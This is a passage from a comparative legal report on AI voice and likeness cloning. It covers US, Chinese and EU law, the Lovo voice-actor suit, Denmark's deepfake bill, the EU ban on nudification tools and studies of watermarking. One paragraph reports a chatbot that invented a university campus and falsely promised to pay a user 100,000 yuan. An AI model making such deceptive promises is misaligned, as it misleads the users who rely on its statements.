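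The third argument was that the claim came too late. A claimant has one year to sue, counted from first publication, and Lovo had published the clones well before May 2023. Oetken allowed the claim to continue because a voice clone, unlike a photograph, keeps producing new material, and republication can restart the one-year period. Otherwise, a company that went a year without being sued after publishing a clone could keep selling it without risk under this statute.

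The actors filed a new complaint on 31 July 2025, and Lovo asked the judge to dismiss their copyright claim over training, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a website that follows AI lawsuits. The judge never ruled on that request. According to Lovo's *Notice of Bankruptcy* (2026), the company filed on 27 May 2026 for Chapter 7, the form of US bankruptcy in which a trustee sells the assets to pay creditors. A bankruptcy filing automatically halts lawsuits against the debtor, so the judge paused the case the next day, less than three weeks before the hearing.

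### The same facts in Beijing and New York

Yin's case in Beijing similarly began when a company turned an actor's recorded speech into a product. Both courts asked whether listeners would recognise the actor, and both decided that control over the recording was separate from control over the voice. That distinction defeated the companies in Beijing, which had relied on the copyright owner's permission, and partly weakened the actors' case in New York, where they had hoped their own copyright would cover the clones.

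The New York statute applies only to advertising and trade, so it would not help Cheng, because the person harassing Cheng in the WeChat group wasn't selling anything. Oetken observed that Lovo's subscribers could be liable for using the clones without the actors' written consent. A New York podcaster who subscribed to Lovo in good faith might therefore have to pay damages, unlike the app operator in Yin's case.

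The cases differ more in outcome than in reasoning. Yin won damages and apologies in a final judgment. Lehrman and Sage won a ruling that does not bind other courts, and as of the latest court filings they have received only the $1,600 Lovo originally paid them.

### Slow, expensive and better for the famous

Critics say that suits like these are slow. Lehrman and Sage heard the podcast two years before a court ruled that they could sue, and almost three years before the company's bankruptcy. A victim can get an injunction sooner, but has to find a lawyer first. Discovery makes US claims easier to prove, but it also makes suits longer and more expensive. In Lovo, the judge partly paused discovery while he considered the motion to dismiss, and the parties later had to extend the deadline to May 2026.

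Cost is a more serious problem for ordinary people than for stars, or for the estates of Presley and Cash, which can afford lawyers. The law does not require fame. The ELVIS Act covers "every individual", and Lehrman's voice only needed to be recognisable. But US lawyers often work for a share of the award, and half of a teacher's modest licence fee would not pay for a week of a lawyer's work. Tennessee's rule on fees leaves nearly everyone in that position.

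Some less famous people do get results. Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actor, Company Request Stay to Settle AI Voice-Over Suit* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a California voice actor was close to settling a suit over an AI voice-over with a Texas company that sells car-cleaning products. But most people have no professional voice to sell, and a class action, in which the same lawyers represent everyone a company has treated the same way, is a better option for them. Lehrman and Sage proposed one for all voice actors whom Lovo had copied without permission, and that proposal survived the 2025 ruling.

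A class action with a minimum award could give the hypothetical cloning firm described earlier a financial reason to add a serious consent check, which would cost it $456,000 a year. If the firm had to pay Illinois's $1,000 minimum to each of 500 people, it would owe $500,000. The claimants would still have to show that the firm, not just its customers, was liable.

They would also need a defendant with money. Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224 and its liabilities at $17,788, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026), so it evidently put little or no value on the actors' claims. The actors can ask for a share of what the bankruptcy trustee collects. But Lovo boasted that it had built its software from thousands of voices, and awarding $1,000 each to 246 of those speakers would have used up everything it owned. However large the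 damages, a small company can't lose more than it has, so the threat of a lawsuit is much stronger against Coca-Cola than against the start-ups that sell many of the cloning tools.

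## Can a face or voice be sold, inherited or parodied?

If Lehrman and Sage had sold Lovo a broad right to clone their voices, the trustee in Lovo's bankruptcy could have tried to sell that right to a stranger, who might then have decided what the cloned voices said. The legality of such a sale depends on whether the law treats a likeness as an asset or as part of the person.

Tennessee's ELVIS Act gives people a property right in their likeness and voice. They can sell that right outright, and it passes to their heirs. China treats a likeness as part of the person. Under Article 992 of the Civil Code, nobody can give up, transfer or inherit a personality right, although Article 993 lets people license their name or portrait.

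The right to use a voice can be worth more to its holder if it can be sold like other assets. A film studio will pay more for a right that it can rely on for decades and resell, and a young singer may need the money. But people will still associate the voice with the singer after the sale. If the buyer makes it endorse a political party, the singer's friends and employers may blame the singer. A singer who sold the right at twenty-two could not have known what the buyer's software would be able to do twenty years later.

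### What a broad contract clause gives away

Suppose an actor signs a contract for a week's work that gives the producer all rights in the actor's voice and appearance, in all media, forever. Five years later, the producer releases a film starring an AI copy of the actor.

In China the actor would have a good chance of stopping the film. The court in Yin's case required informed consent to the AI use itself. Article 1021 of the Civil Code also requires judges to resolve doubts about a portrait licence in favour of the person portrayed. Under Article 1022, the actor can end a licence with no fixed term at any time, with reasonable notice. A fixed-term licence is harder to end, because the actor needs a good reason and may have to compensate the producer. These articles concern portraits, but Article 1023 probably extends them to voices.

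In Tennessee the producer could argue that the actor had simply sold the right. California limits that argument. Since 1 January 2025 AB 2602, now section 927 of the state's Labor Code, has made a clause in a contract for personal or professional services unenforceable if all of the following are true:

- It lets the hirer use a digital replica in place of work that the actor would otherwise have done in person.
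- It does not describe the intended uses in reasonably specific terms.
- The actor had neither a lawyer who negotiated the replica rights, with the terms clearly set out in a signed document, nor a union agreement that expressly covers replicas.

The clause then becomes unenforceable for new performances by the replica, but the rest of the contract remains valid. This would probably help the actor, who signed alone and agreed only to "all media". But a producer can avoid the problem by listing the intended uses, however many there are and however little they pay. Even a vague clause remains enforceable if the uses fit the contract and the basic character of the original recording. The statute covers only contracts for services, so it does not protect someone who uploads a photo to an app and accepts its terms.

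New York adopted almost the same rule for service contracts in section 5-302 of its General Obligations Law, also in force since the start of 2025. Since June 2025, its Fashion Workers Act has given models more protection by requiring clients to get their written consent to a replica. The consent must set out the scope, purpose, pay and duration.

These US laws protect people while they negotiate, whereas China's rules also protect them after they sign. An actor who signs a detailed clause with a lawyer's help and later regrets it cannot use AB 2602 to get out of it. In China, the same actor might be able to leave the deal by paying compensation. This difference is narrower than the contrast between property rights and personality rights suggests.

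New York courts treat a living person's right as personal, and the old rules that create it, sections 50 and 51, appear in a part of the Civil Rights Law headed "Right of Privacy". For the dead, section 50-f creates a property right that heirs can sell.

### What heirs can sell

| State | Whose likeness | How long after death |
|---|---|---|
| California | People whose likeness had commercial value when they died | 70 years |
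| New York | Professional performers, and people whose likeness had commercial value, if they lived in the state | 40 years |
| Tennessee | Everyone | 10 years, then for as long as commercial use continues |

In all three states, the heirs or anyone who has bought the right from them can give permission. In Tennessee the right ends only after two years without commercial use, so in principle it can last forever.

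California's law on the use of dead people's likenesses used to exempt films, songs and other entertainment, so a studio could in principle put a digital copy of a dead star into a new film without permission. Since January 2025, under AB 1836, anyone who makes or distributes such a copy in a film, programme or sound recording without permission owes at least $10,000. The law exempts news, criticism, satire and parody. It also exempts documentaries and biographical works, unless they deliberately mislead audiences into believing the dead person took part.

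New York's 2021 rule was weaker. It covered replicas of dead performers in scripted works and live music, and a producer could avoid liability with a conspicuous disclaimer. In December 2025, the governor signed an amendment that tightened the rule on heirs' consent.

Treating a likeness as property also lets people control its use after death. The actor Robin Williams left his publicity rights to a charity and barred their use for 25 years after he died in 2014. Chinese law gives people less control, because close relatives can sue over a harmful copy but do not inherit a right to license the likeness.

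However, a likeness that counts as an asset can be taxed. In 2021 the US Tax Court valued Michael Jackson's image and likeness at about $4.2 million at the time of his death, while the tax authority had argued for $161 million. If the authority had won, his heirs might have had to license his likeness heavily to pay the tax.

### Denmark's bill

Denmark wants to put a personality right and a saleable right into the same statute. Nine parties agreed on the plan in June 2025, according to the Danish Ministry of Culture, and many later accounts treated the law as almost certain to pass. Alma Eggers, in *Copyrighting Voice and Image* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), expected it to take effect on 31 March 2026, but the *Draft act amending the Copyright Act*, which the government notified to the European Commission, gave the date as 1 July.

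Denmark missed both dates. IP Helpdesk's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026) still described the rules as a proposal on 1 June. The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced the bill on 8 October and hoped it would take effect at the turn of the year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). The News International's *Denmark moves to ban AI deepfakes shared without consent* (2026) noted the same day that parliament still had to approve it. Parliament does not appear to have approved it by early December 2026.

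The notified draft has two main provisions. Section 73a would protect everyone against realistic digital imitations of their appearance, voice or movements. Section 65a would protect performers and artists against realistic digital imitations of their performances. Both would apply only when someone makes the imitation available to the public, so cloning a voice at home would remain lawful. Protection under both would last until 50 years after the year of the person's death.

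Under section 73a, consent must be voluntary, specific and informed, and the publisher has to prove that the person gave it. The person can withdraw consent to future publication at any time, but any contract they have signed remains in force and they may owe something under it. Section 65a instead applies the Copyright Act's rules on transfer and inheritance, so a performer can sell the right.

That difference could matter a great deal to voice actors. The ministry's notes place a cloned book reading under section 65a and a cloned private interview under section 73a. Someone like Yin, who reads aloud for a living, would therefore hold a saleable right in the imitations most likely to replace paid work. The performers who most need protection from broad contracts would have less of it than people who don't perform, such as schoolteachers.

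The draft is also weaker than its publicity suggests. An imitation counts as realistic only if people could confuse it with the real person. The ministry says that adding discreet fangs or elven ears might not prevent confusion, but neon green skin and pink eyes would make it much less likely. It adds that an imitation clearly labelled as digital will not normally be confusing enough to fall under section 73a. An advertiser could then clone the teacher, label the clip and argue that it needed no consent. By contrast, a label would probably not have defeated Lehmann's claim.

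### Is copyright the wrong law for it?

The best-known critic of tradable likeness rights is Bernt Hugenholtz, an emeritus professor of intellectual property law in Amsterdam. His *Deepfakes: IP Is Not the Cure* (2026) argues that intellectual property rewards people for making things, and people don't make their own faces. Copyright is also meant to help works circulate by letting people trade in them, so he argues that a tradable right in one's likeness would encourage deepfakes. It would mainly benefit stars, their estates and the entertainment industry. A similar bill in the Netherlands would protect a likeness for 70 years after death and generally allow licensing. He fears that technology companies could buy up ordinary people's rights and later sell deepfakes of the dead to their families.

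The European Commission also doubts that intellectual property is the right tool, and told Denmark so in comments on the draft in February 2026. *EU asks Denmark to revise deepfake draft law* (Preiss, 2026) reports that the Commission asked for changes because it saw a risk that the draft would breach EU rules, expand platforms' liability and depart from the AI Act. COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns on copyright, had raised several of the same points during the Danish consultation, according to its *European Commission echoes concerns about Danish copyright proposal on deepfakes* (2026).

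Hugenholtz's argument about trade is much stronger against the Dutch bill and section 65a than against section 73a, where people can withdraw consent. The length of protection also matters a great deal for his examples, Charlie Chaplin and Elvis Presley. Both died in 1977, so a 50-year term would end in 2027, about a year after the Danish bill might take effect, while a 70-year term would run until 2047.

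The ministry's reasons for using the Copyright Act are that it already governs much of the material people use to make imitations, and that the protection for ordinary people is closely related to the protection for performers. The more practical reason is the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires platforms to handle notices about illegal content and senders to explain why the content is illegal. Karttunen, in *The Danish approach to copyright and deepfakes*, a research note for the European Parliament, reports that Danish lawyers welcomed the extra certainty.

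Existing Danish law makes that explanation difficult. The criminal provision on identity theft requires intent and an "improper" use of someone's image, and a moderator can hardly judge either from a clip. Under section 73a, the moderator would mainly have to decide whether the imitation is realistic and whether the person agreed to it. The sender of the notice can answer the second question.

That is a good argument for a clear rule, but the rule does not have to be in the Copyright Act. The Digital Services Act applies to anything that is illegal under national law, so a separate Danish statute on likeness would give platforms the same ground for removal. Using copyright law makes a practical difference mainly for performers, because section 65a would also subject sharing platforms to the stricter liability they face for copyright infringement.

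In August 2025, Hugenholtz further objected in Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Deepfake Bills in Denmark and the Netherlands* that a 2022 study for the Dutch justice ministry had found that existing law already gave victims enough rights, and that the problem was enforcing them against anonymous people abroad. Platforms can partly solve this by removing clips, which they can do without knowing who posted them. However, Karttunen points out that large platforms would only have to block the content in Denmark, so a clone of a Danish teacher would stay visible in Sweden.

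Eggers takes the other side, at least for performers. She thinks personality rights mainly let people block uses of their likeness or voice, and that courts have no established way to price a voice. She would allow trade but add moral rights, which an author keeps even after selling the copyright and can use to object to distortions of the work. Lehmann's case weakens her point about price, because the Berlin court priced his voice from ordinary market evidence even though no intellectual property right covered it.

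### Parody, news and art

| | Parody | News | Fiction and art |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | No express exception | Allowed where the use is unavoidable | No general exception |
| Germany | Judges weigh it against the person's interests | Broad exception for current events, subject to the same weighing | Exception for some artistic uses, subject to the same weighing |
| Danish draft, section 73a | Allowed unless it is seriously harmful misinformation | Existing fakes can appear in reports about them | Covered only if it is satire, pastiche or similar |
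| United States | Usually protected | Usually protected | Usually protected in films and books, less so on merchandise |

In the EU, whether someone may use another person's likeness for a joke depends mainly on data protection law and national personality law. The AI Act's lighter labelling rule for art and satire does not affect these laws.

China's Civil Code allows limited uses of a portrait without consent. Article 1020 covers personal study, art appreciation, teaching, research and unavoidable uses in news reporting, and Article 999 allows reasonable use in reporting and "public opinion supervision" in the public interest. A comedian could invoke "public opinion supervision" or a general clause on the public interest, but a judge would have to interpret the provision as covering satire.

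The Danish draft exempts satire, parody and criticism of those in power, unless the imitation is misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests. The ministry's examples include a realistic fake of a police chief calling for vigilante justice and a fake public figure urging people to make large financial transactions. Because people often watch clips with the sound off, both the picture and the audio should make the joke clear. Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) reports that the October bill keeps a similar limit.

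Justitia, a Danish think tank that works on free speech, objected that Danish law has no clear definition of misinformation, according to Folketinget's *Spørgsmål 29*, a parliamentary question. Stampe, the minister, admits that the line will be hard to draw and wants to leave it to the courts. But a platform would have to decide long before any court did, and it has little reason to risk liability for somebody else's satire. After somebody turned a photo from Stampe's own profile into a video in which she appeared to speak, she told B.T. that seeing her face manipulated felt like a violation, even with a note at the end calling it satire.

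In the United States, the First Amendment limits what a legislature can forbid, regardless of the exceptions written into a law. Courts have developed several tests for likeness claims. In *Comedy III v. Saderup* (2001), the California Supreme Court asked whether a work transformed a celebrity's likeness into something new, and ruled that charcoal drawings of the Three Stooges sold on T-shirts did not. An AI clone would often fail this test because it is meant to look or sound exactly like the original.

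Films have more freedom to portray real people. In 2018 a California appeals court rejected Olivia de Havilland's claim over a television series in which an actress played her, holding that the makers did not need her permission. California's AB 1836 does require permission when a replica, rather than an actor, plays certain dead performers. A studio could argue that the US Constitution does not allow the law to treat replicas and actors differently, while the heirs could reply that a replica takes from the performance it copies.

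Whether an AI parody is lawful depends heavily on the country. In 2024 Christopher Kohls published a mock campaign advert in which an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice ridiculed her candidacy. California then passed AB 2839, which restricted deceptive AI content about elections and required parodies to carry a label. A federal judge blocked most of the law within weeks and struck it down in August 2025 for violating the First Amendment. AB 2839 was an election law, not a likeness law, but the judge's reasoning would also make it hard for a state to let politicians suppress satire through the right of publicity. Under the Danish draft, the advert would probably be lawful if viewers could tell that it was a joke. In China, Kohls would have needed Harris's consent under the deep synthesis provisions.

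### What better drafting could settle

Much of the argument over contracts is about drafting. Even a legislature that treats likeness as property can require specific terms and separate consent, as California and New York have partly done. It could also limit how long a licence lasts, which would help someone who signed at twenty-two without deterring studios that need a right for only one film. Which part of the law a statute sits in also matters less than the Danish debate suggests, provided that section 65a does not bring contract rules that leave performers worse off.

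A sentence or two would fix the other gaps in the Danish draft. Section 73a protects people for 50 years after death but does not name anyone who can consent on their behalf. The government could also define misinformation and state whether a labelled imitation still requires permission.

Careful legal drafting can't settle whether an adult may permanently sell control of their own voice, because the disagreement is about principle. A permanent sale is either valid or not, and people who think a voice is part of the person will object even if the seller had a good lawyer and was well paid. Selling a dead person's likeness raises the same problem, since the dead cannot agree to a new use. Satire raises a third question of principle when it deceives people its maker never meant to deceive. In that case, Danish law would put the harmed person first if the danger is serious, while US courts usually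 protect the speaker unless the law restricting the speech meets a very demanding standard.

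## When is the maker of the tool responsible?

People whose voices are cloned without permission would often rather pursue the company whose software made the copy than the user, because some users are anonymous and most have little money. In Tennessee, whether they can depends on the tool's main purpose. In the EU, it depends largely on what the copy depicts, because a new ban on AI tools covers only intimate and sexual material. In China, it depends on whether the company was careless, which is hard to deny if it ignored a complaint.

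### Tennessee's clause on tools

The ELVIS Act's third ground for suing covers anyone who distributes, transmits or otherwise makes available an algorithm, tool or other technology or service. It applies only if the technology or service's "primary purpose or function" is to produce "a particular, identifiable individual's photograph, voice, or likeness". The defendant must also know that the individual did not authorise making that photograph, voice or likeness available, according to AGORA's *ELVIS Act (Tennessee)* (2024).

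A general-purpose model probably isn't covered, because of the word "particular". The Qwen team's model can clone any voice from a 3-second clip, and its main function is to speak in whatever voice the user supplies. But a model fine-tuned on one singer has almost no use other than imitating that singer, so whoever uploads it to a sharing site could be liable without ever generating a song.

Cloning services fall somewhere in between. When a customer uploads a clip, the service often stores an identifier for that voice, and a singer could argue that the stored voice is itself a "technology" or "service" with only one function. That argument is strong if the company offers the voice to other customers in a public library. If only the uploader can use the voice, the claim fails unless the company knows whose voice it is, which it may not.

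Lawyers sometimes describe the clause more broadly than its text allows. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a guide for practitioners, says the clause extends to developers and platforms. That is true for a dedicated tool but probably not for an ordinary voice app. The law firm Benesch lists creating a tool among the prohibited acts. The Act does not mention creation, so a laboratory that trains a model on one singer and never releases it has not broken this clause.

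The clause resembles an older US copyright rule. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that Sony was not liable for infringement by people who used its video recorders, because the recorders had substantial lawful uses. A general voice model also has many lawful uses.

### The EU's ban on intimate-image tools

The EU's ban can reach general-purpose tools as well as dedicated ones. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the ban was not in the European Commission's November 2025 proposal. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, and the European Parliament each added a version in March 2026, after an international outcry over nude images made with Grok.

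A published EU regulation adds two points to Article 5(1) of the AI Act. Point (ba) bans putting on the market, putting into service or using an AI system that, without an identifiable person's explicit consent, generates or manipulates realistic images, video, audio or similar material of their intimate parts or of them engaged in sexually explicit activities. Point (bb) bans the same acts for systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent.

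A provider breaks the ban if such output is the system's intended purpose. The AI Act defines intended purpose partly by the provider's own instructions and advertising, so the operator of a site that promises to undress anyone in a photo has supplied the evidence. A provider who offers the tool for something else, such as general photo editing, breaks the ban only if all of the following are true:

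- Because of the system's design, training, capabilities or user-facing functions, the banned output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome".
- Users can get that output without "significant technical modification".
- The provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent it, and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

The word "reproducible" should protect a provider whose system produces a single anomalous result. An inspector who repeatedly gets a nude image from the same prompt has much better evidence against the provider.

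Recital 12, part of the regulation's explanatory introduction, describes adequate safeguards as ones that match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the banned output. A provider that keeps no test results will find it hard to show that its safeguards do this. Providers must also plan for attempts to get round the safeguards and correct the problem when one succeeds.

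The ban does not cover cartoonish pictures, so it would not apply to the anime portrait of Cheng. A service that makes sexual images of consenting adults can stay on the market if it can reliably collect and prove the consent of the person depicted. Deployers break the ban only if they use a system to deliberately make the banned material, which includes misusing a lawful tool but not producing a nude image by accident. Private individuals are not deployers, but someone who uses AI at home to undress a classmate in a photo may face prosecution under national criminal law.

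The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but for small and medium-sized companies it is whichever is lower, as Jarovsky explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). So the hypothetical cloning firm described earlier would pay at most $159,600. Blocking explicit scripts should cost it far less, because few of its customers write them. A fine too small to make the firm check everyone's consent could still persuade it to install a filter, if it expected inspectors to catch it without one.

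Enforcement varies by country. Cuatrecasas notes that the AI Office can carry out on-site inspections and impose fines, but national authorities supervise most systems. In late November 2026, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026).

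By the time the ban took effect, the Commission had also begun asking Google, Apple and Meta about their role in distributing such apps, Stanciuc reported in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026). This could work better than fining operators who hide abroad, because those operators still need app stores and adverts to find customers.

### Fault in China's courts

Chinese courts treat generative AI as a service. If they treated it as a product, a maker could be liable for a defect even after taking every reasonable precaution. The question came up in a lawsuit by a user whose chatbot had invented a university campus and promised to pay the user 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* reports that the Hangzhou Internet Court applied the ordinary fault rule in Article 1165 of the Civil Code. According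 to Sixth Tone, the user therefore had to prove both the developer's fault and actual harm, and lost. Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, notes that neither side appealed.

Copyright cases show in more detail what counts as fault. Users of a platform in Hangzhou uploaded pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, to train small add-on models that could draw the character. PatientDesk AI uses the same technique to fine-tune voices. The platform argued that it supplied a neutral tool, that users had uploaded all the material and that it had a complaints procedure, according to CMS. In December 2024 the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court nevertheless held the platform liable for contributing to the infringement. It should have known about the infringement and had not taken the necessary measures, according to Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026). Hogan Lovells says that how careful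 the platform had to be depended on the nature of the service, how the platform made money and how famous the character was.

A Shanghai court reached the opposite result in November 2025 over add-on models of Medusa, a character from the series *Fights Break Sphere*. According to Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026*, it held the user liable but not the platform, which had a complaints procedure and intellectual property terms in its user agreement. Pascal's Chatbot Q&As, a newsletter that relies on machine-assisted summaries, adds that the platform removed every Medusa model after receiving the complaint, updated its keyword filters and alerted AI platforms abroad. Both platforms had terms and a complaints procedure, so the Shanghai platform's response to the complaint may explain much of the difference.

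Judges also consider what a tool is for. eHangzhou's *China's first AI-generated 'social recommendation post' case* (2026) describes a case in which a court ordered two companies to pay 100,000 yuan (about $14,700) over a tool that wrote fake recommendations for social media. The court found that the companies had breached their duty of care in both how they ran the tool and the purpose it served.

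### One cloned singer under three laws

Suppose a general voice app asks users to tick a box confirming that they have consent. A user uploads a 20-second clip of a Nashville singer, makes the clone perform a new song and posts it on a video site for fun. The company has never heard of the singer. Suppose also that each court applies its own law, although a court might apply foreign law to a foreign singer's case. The comparison uses German law for the EU because personality law differs between member states.

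| | The user | The app company | Who has to prove what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee | Liable for publishing the voice | Probably not liable | The singer proves that the voice is identifiable and that the user knew there was no permission |
| Germany | Liable under personality law | Not covered by the intimate-image ban; possibly liable under data protection law | The singer proves that listeners would recognise the voice; the company has to justify its use of the clip |
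| China | Liable for infringing the right in the voice | Probably not liable before a complaint | The singer proves identifiability and fault, but in a data protection claim the company must disprove fault |

In Tennessee the singer's label could sue the user instead. Neither the singer nor the label could easily hold the company liable, because copying this singer is not the app's primary purpose. The Act's publication ground doesn't help them either, because it covers voices made available to the public, and the app returned the file to one customer. Presley's rights holders would have a similar problem using the tool clause against Suno, whose software generates songs of every kind.

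In Germany the user could owe a licence fee even without being at fault, as in Lehmann's case. Hogan Lovells records that Lehmann sued the YouTuber and not the company that supplied the voice, so the Berlin court did not have to decide what the supplier owed. The singer's best argument against the app company is that it had no legal ground under the GDPR for processing the clip. The company would probably reply that it only follows its customers' instructions, and that they are responsible for finding a legal ground.

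In China the singer could argue that the company should have known. This argument is stronger for a star, whose voice the company could have screened for, than for a singer with a small local following. If the app never reminded users to get consent, the company also broke the deep synthesis provisions, which would help to prove fault.

A singer may also fail to prove that the voice is theirs. The firm Marks & Clerk describes a case in Chengdu about an AI voice called "Meng Shuai". A professional voice actor submitted four voiceprint reports showing a similarity of 88% to 95%, and the developer submitted two showing about 65% and 63%. The developer said it had trained the voice on open-source or licensed data, and the court did not make it reveal the sources. In December 2024 the court rejected the actor's claim, finding that the public would not connect the voice with the actor and that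 the actor had to tolerate some similarity "within reasonable limits".

The Beijing court in Yin's case had also accepted recognition by the public in a relevant field, which is a much easier test to meet for a professional known only to advertisers. The Supreme People's Court has since endorsed that ruling, so the Beijing approach will probably prevail.

The logs record which clip the user uploaded, which would be enough to answer most questions in the singer's case. A claimant in Tennessee could demand the logs through discovery. The Chengdu case suggests that a judge in China might not order the company to hand them over.

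### If the app advertises celebrity voices

If the app's home page offers the singer's voice by name, the company is using the singer's name to sell subscriptions. In Tennessee, the Act's advertising ground covers that whatever the tool is mainly for. The tool clause also becomes much easier to use. Benesch's example is an AI tool built to let others make songs in the voice and style of Elvis Presley, Reba McEntire or Bruce Springsteen. The company might object that a library of 200 voices has no "particular" individual as its purpose. A judge would probably treat each ready-made voice as a separate tool, since otherwise a company could avoid liability by copying more people.

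German law would also treat the company itself as having used the voice, so it could owe a licence fee even if it believed it had permission. In He's case in China, the bookkeeping company lost even though users had uploaded the photographs. This company would be in a worse position there because it supplies and advertises the singer's voice itself, so it could hardly claim to be neutral.

### If the clone is sexual

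An explicit recording in the singer's voice could bring the app under the ban in Article 5, which covers audio. Under Recital 12, a voice can be realistic without fully matching the real one. A recording that imitates the sounds of sex probably counts as material of a person engaged in "sexually explicit activities". It is less clear whether the ban covers a clone that reads an erotic story aloud. The authority would have to show that the output was foreseeable and reproducible, and that the company lacked adequate safeguards. The singer would receive no part of the fine, but the regulation does not affect national claims over image, privacy and dignity.

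A separate Tennessee law allows civil and criminal action against anyone who discloses an intimate digital depiction of a person without consent, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The database ungovr lists a Preventing Deepfake Images Act, in force since 1 July 2025. The law covers disclosure, so it would normally apply to the tool's user and not its maker, and it may not cover sound without pictures. The user would still be liable under the ELVIS Act for publishing the voice.

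China can prosecute the people who run an app for profiting from obscene content, whether or not the person copied complains. According to China Daily, a Shanghai court did so in September 2025, sentencing the developer of Alien Chat, a companion app built on an overseas AI model, to four years in prison and its operator to 18 months. The case concerned users' conversations with an AI character, not a copy of a real person, but a company that earned money from explicit clones would run a similar risk.

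### If the company ignores a complaint

A complaint matters most in China, where a provider that does not act promptly on a valid notice becomes liable. The person copied then no longer has to show that the provider should have spotted the clone on its own.

It is harder to say what counts as taking action against copied voices than against copied pictures. In another Ultraman case, the Guangzhou Internet Court ordered a provider to add keyword filters, according to Bird & Bird's *Liability of AI Service Providers for Copyright Infringement*. A keyword filter would not stop a user who uploads a clip of a singer without typing the singer's name. To catch the clip, the company would have to compare new uploads with a sample of the singer's voice, and the singer would have to agree to provide one.

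In Tennessee, a complaint gives the company knowledge but does not change the tool's primary purpose, so a company that only returns files to its customers could ignore the complaint without breaking the tool clause. If it also hosts the song in a public gallery, the publication ground could apply once it knows. The company might then rely on Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from many claims over their users' posts. Courts disagree on whether it covers claims under state likeness statutes.

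In the EU the singer can complain to a data protection authority if the company refuses to delete the clip. A company that hosts the song also loses its protection under the Digital Services Act if it knows the song is illegal and leaves it up. Ignoring a report about sexual material could even turn a lawful system into a banned one, because the safeguards that Article 5 of the AI Act requires include correcting reported misuse.

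### Should toolmakers have stricter duties?

In the original example the singer can sue the user almost anywhere, but a teenager with no savings cannot pay much. The company designed the tick box, earned the subscription fee and holds the evidence. It could also have prevented the copy at a modest cost. A stricter law could require companies to run a spoken check before making an instant clone, as PatientDesk AI does for fine-tuned voices.

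Stricter duties on developers could also solve the problem of proof. Critics of the Chengdu judgment, as summarised by Marks & Clerk, argue that it let the developer plead confidentiality and left the actor to prove what was in the training data. Requiring the developer to show where the voice came from would have given the actor a fairer chance at little risk to an honest developer.

Open models make such duties harder to justify. The Qwen team cannot check consent on someone else's laptop or withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. If it had to pay for every unauthorised clone, it would probably stop publishing its models, and lawful users would lose them too. The AI Act does not exempt open-source systems from Article 5, but under Recital 12, which corrections are reasonable depends partly on how the provider releases its system. This is fair to developers, but it means the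 law requires the least of them where misuse is hardest to stop.

The provider's responsibility then depends largely on what counts as a "significant technical modification". If removing a model's safeguards takes an expert several weeks, the provider should not be responsible for the result. But Saygili and colleagues can train a voice add-on in about two minutes of computing. If removing the safeguards took as little effort, the change would be hard to call significant.

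Strict consent checks can also block lawful copies. A check that requires the person being copied to read a random sentence aloud would stop someone who has lost their speech through illness from recreating their voice from old recordings. It would also block a new song in a dead singer's voice, even if the singer's heirs had agreed to it. In the United States, a satirist usually doesn't need permission to imitate a politician, but a company that had to pay for every mistake would probably refuse to help.

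These are good reasons not to make companies pay for every unauthorised clone however careful they were, but weaker reasons to let a company that runs its own service rely on a tick box. Such a company controls every upload, and its staff could review the exceptions by hand. Tennessee could cover these services without affecting open models by making a hosted service liable if it keeps cloning a voice after the voice's owner has objected.

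A duty on hosted services would still push some users towards open models. The hypothetical firm would lose a fifth of its customers if it added a serious consent check, and some of them would clone voices at home without one. The check would mainly stop people who lack the skill or patience to do that, such as a pupil who wants to embarrass a teacher.

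## Have labelling rules changed what developers build?

Labelling is much easier for a toolmaker than checking consent. The company doesn't have to find out who is in a photo, and a mark that nobody notices should drive away few customers. If any rule on AI copies has changed what developers build, the change should appear first in labelling. Outsiders can also test for it by generating a picture, saving the file and looking for marks.

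Researchers have good evidence that marking is spreading, at least for pictures and video, but much less evidence that it helps the people whose faces and voices are copied.

### Fifty image generators in 2025

*Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) tested 50 widely used image generators before the EU's marking duty applied. Ten, such as ChatGPT and Midjourney, came from companies that had trained their own model. Thirty were apps and websites that the researchers found through Google Search and Apple's App Store, most of which ran on somebody else's model. The last ten were models and small apps on Hugging Face, where developers share open models.

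The researchers asked each tool for a neutral picture ("A PhD student") and for a deepfake of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. If a tool refused the second request, they asked for a picture of a flood in Maastricht. They then searched the documentation, any public code and the saved files for marks.

Nineteen of the 50 tools (38%) used a machine-readable marking, most commonly metadata, and five of those marked only some of their images. Eight of the ten companies with their own model marked their images, but only eleven of the other 40 tools did. Many smaller apps ran on models from Stability AI or Black Forest Labs, whose software can add an invisible watermark, but the finished apps often did not include it.

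Nine tools put a visible label on the deepfake. Five of them let users avoid the label, for instance by ticking a box or paying for a subscription, so only four (8%) always applied one. That figure is a poor measure of compliance because Rijsbosch and the other two researchers treated a company that runs an image generator as both provider and deployer. Under the Commission's later guidelines, the professional who uses the tool is mainly responsible for the visible label.

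### What the big companies' files carry now

The same team, with two more researchers, ran a smaller test on 21 September 2026 (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026, *Drowning in AI Slop*). They used ten popular tools to make 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street. Fifteen of the files carried a machine-readable marking.

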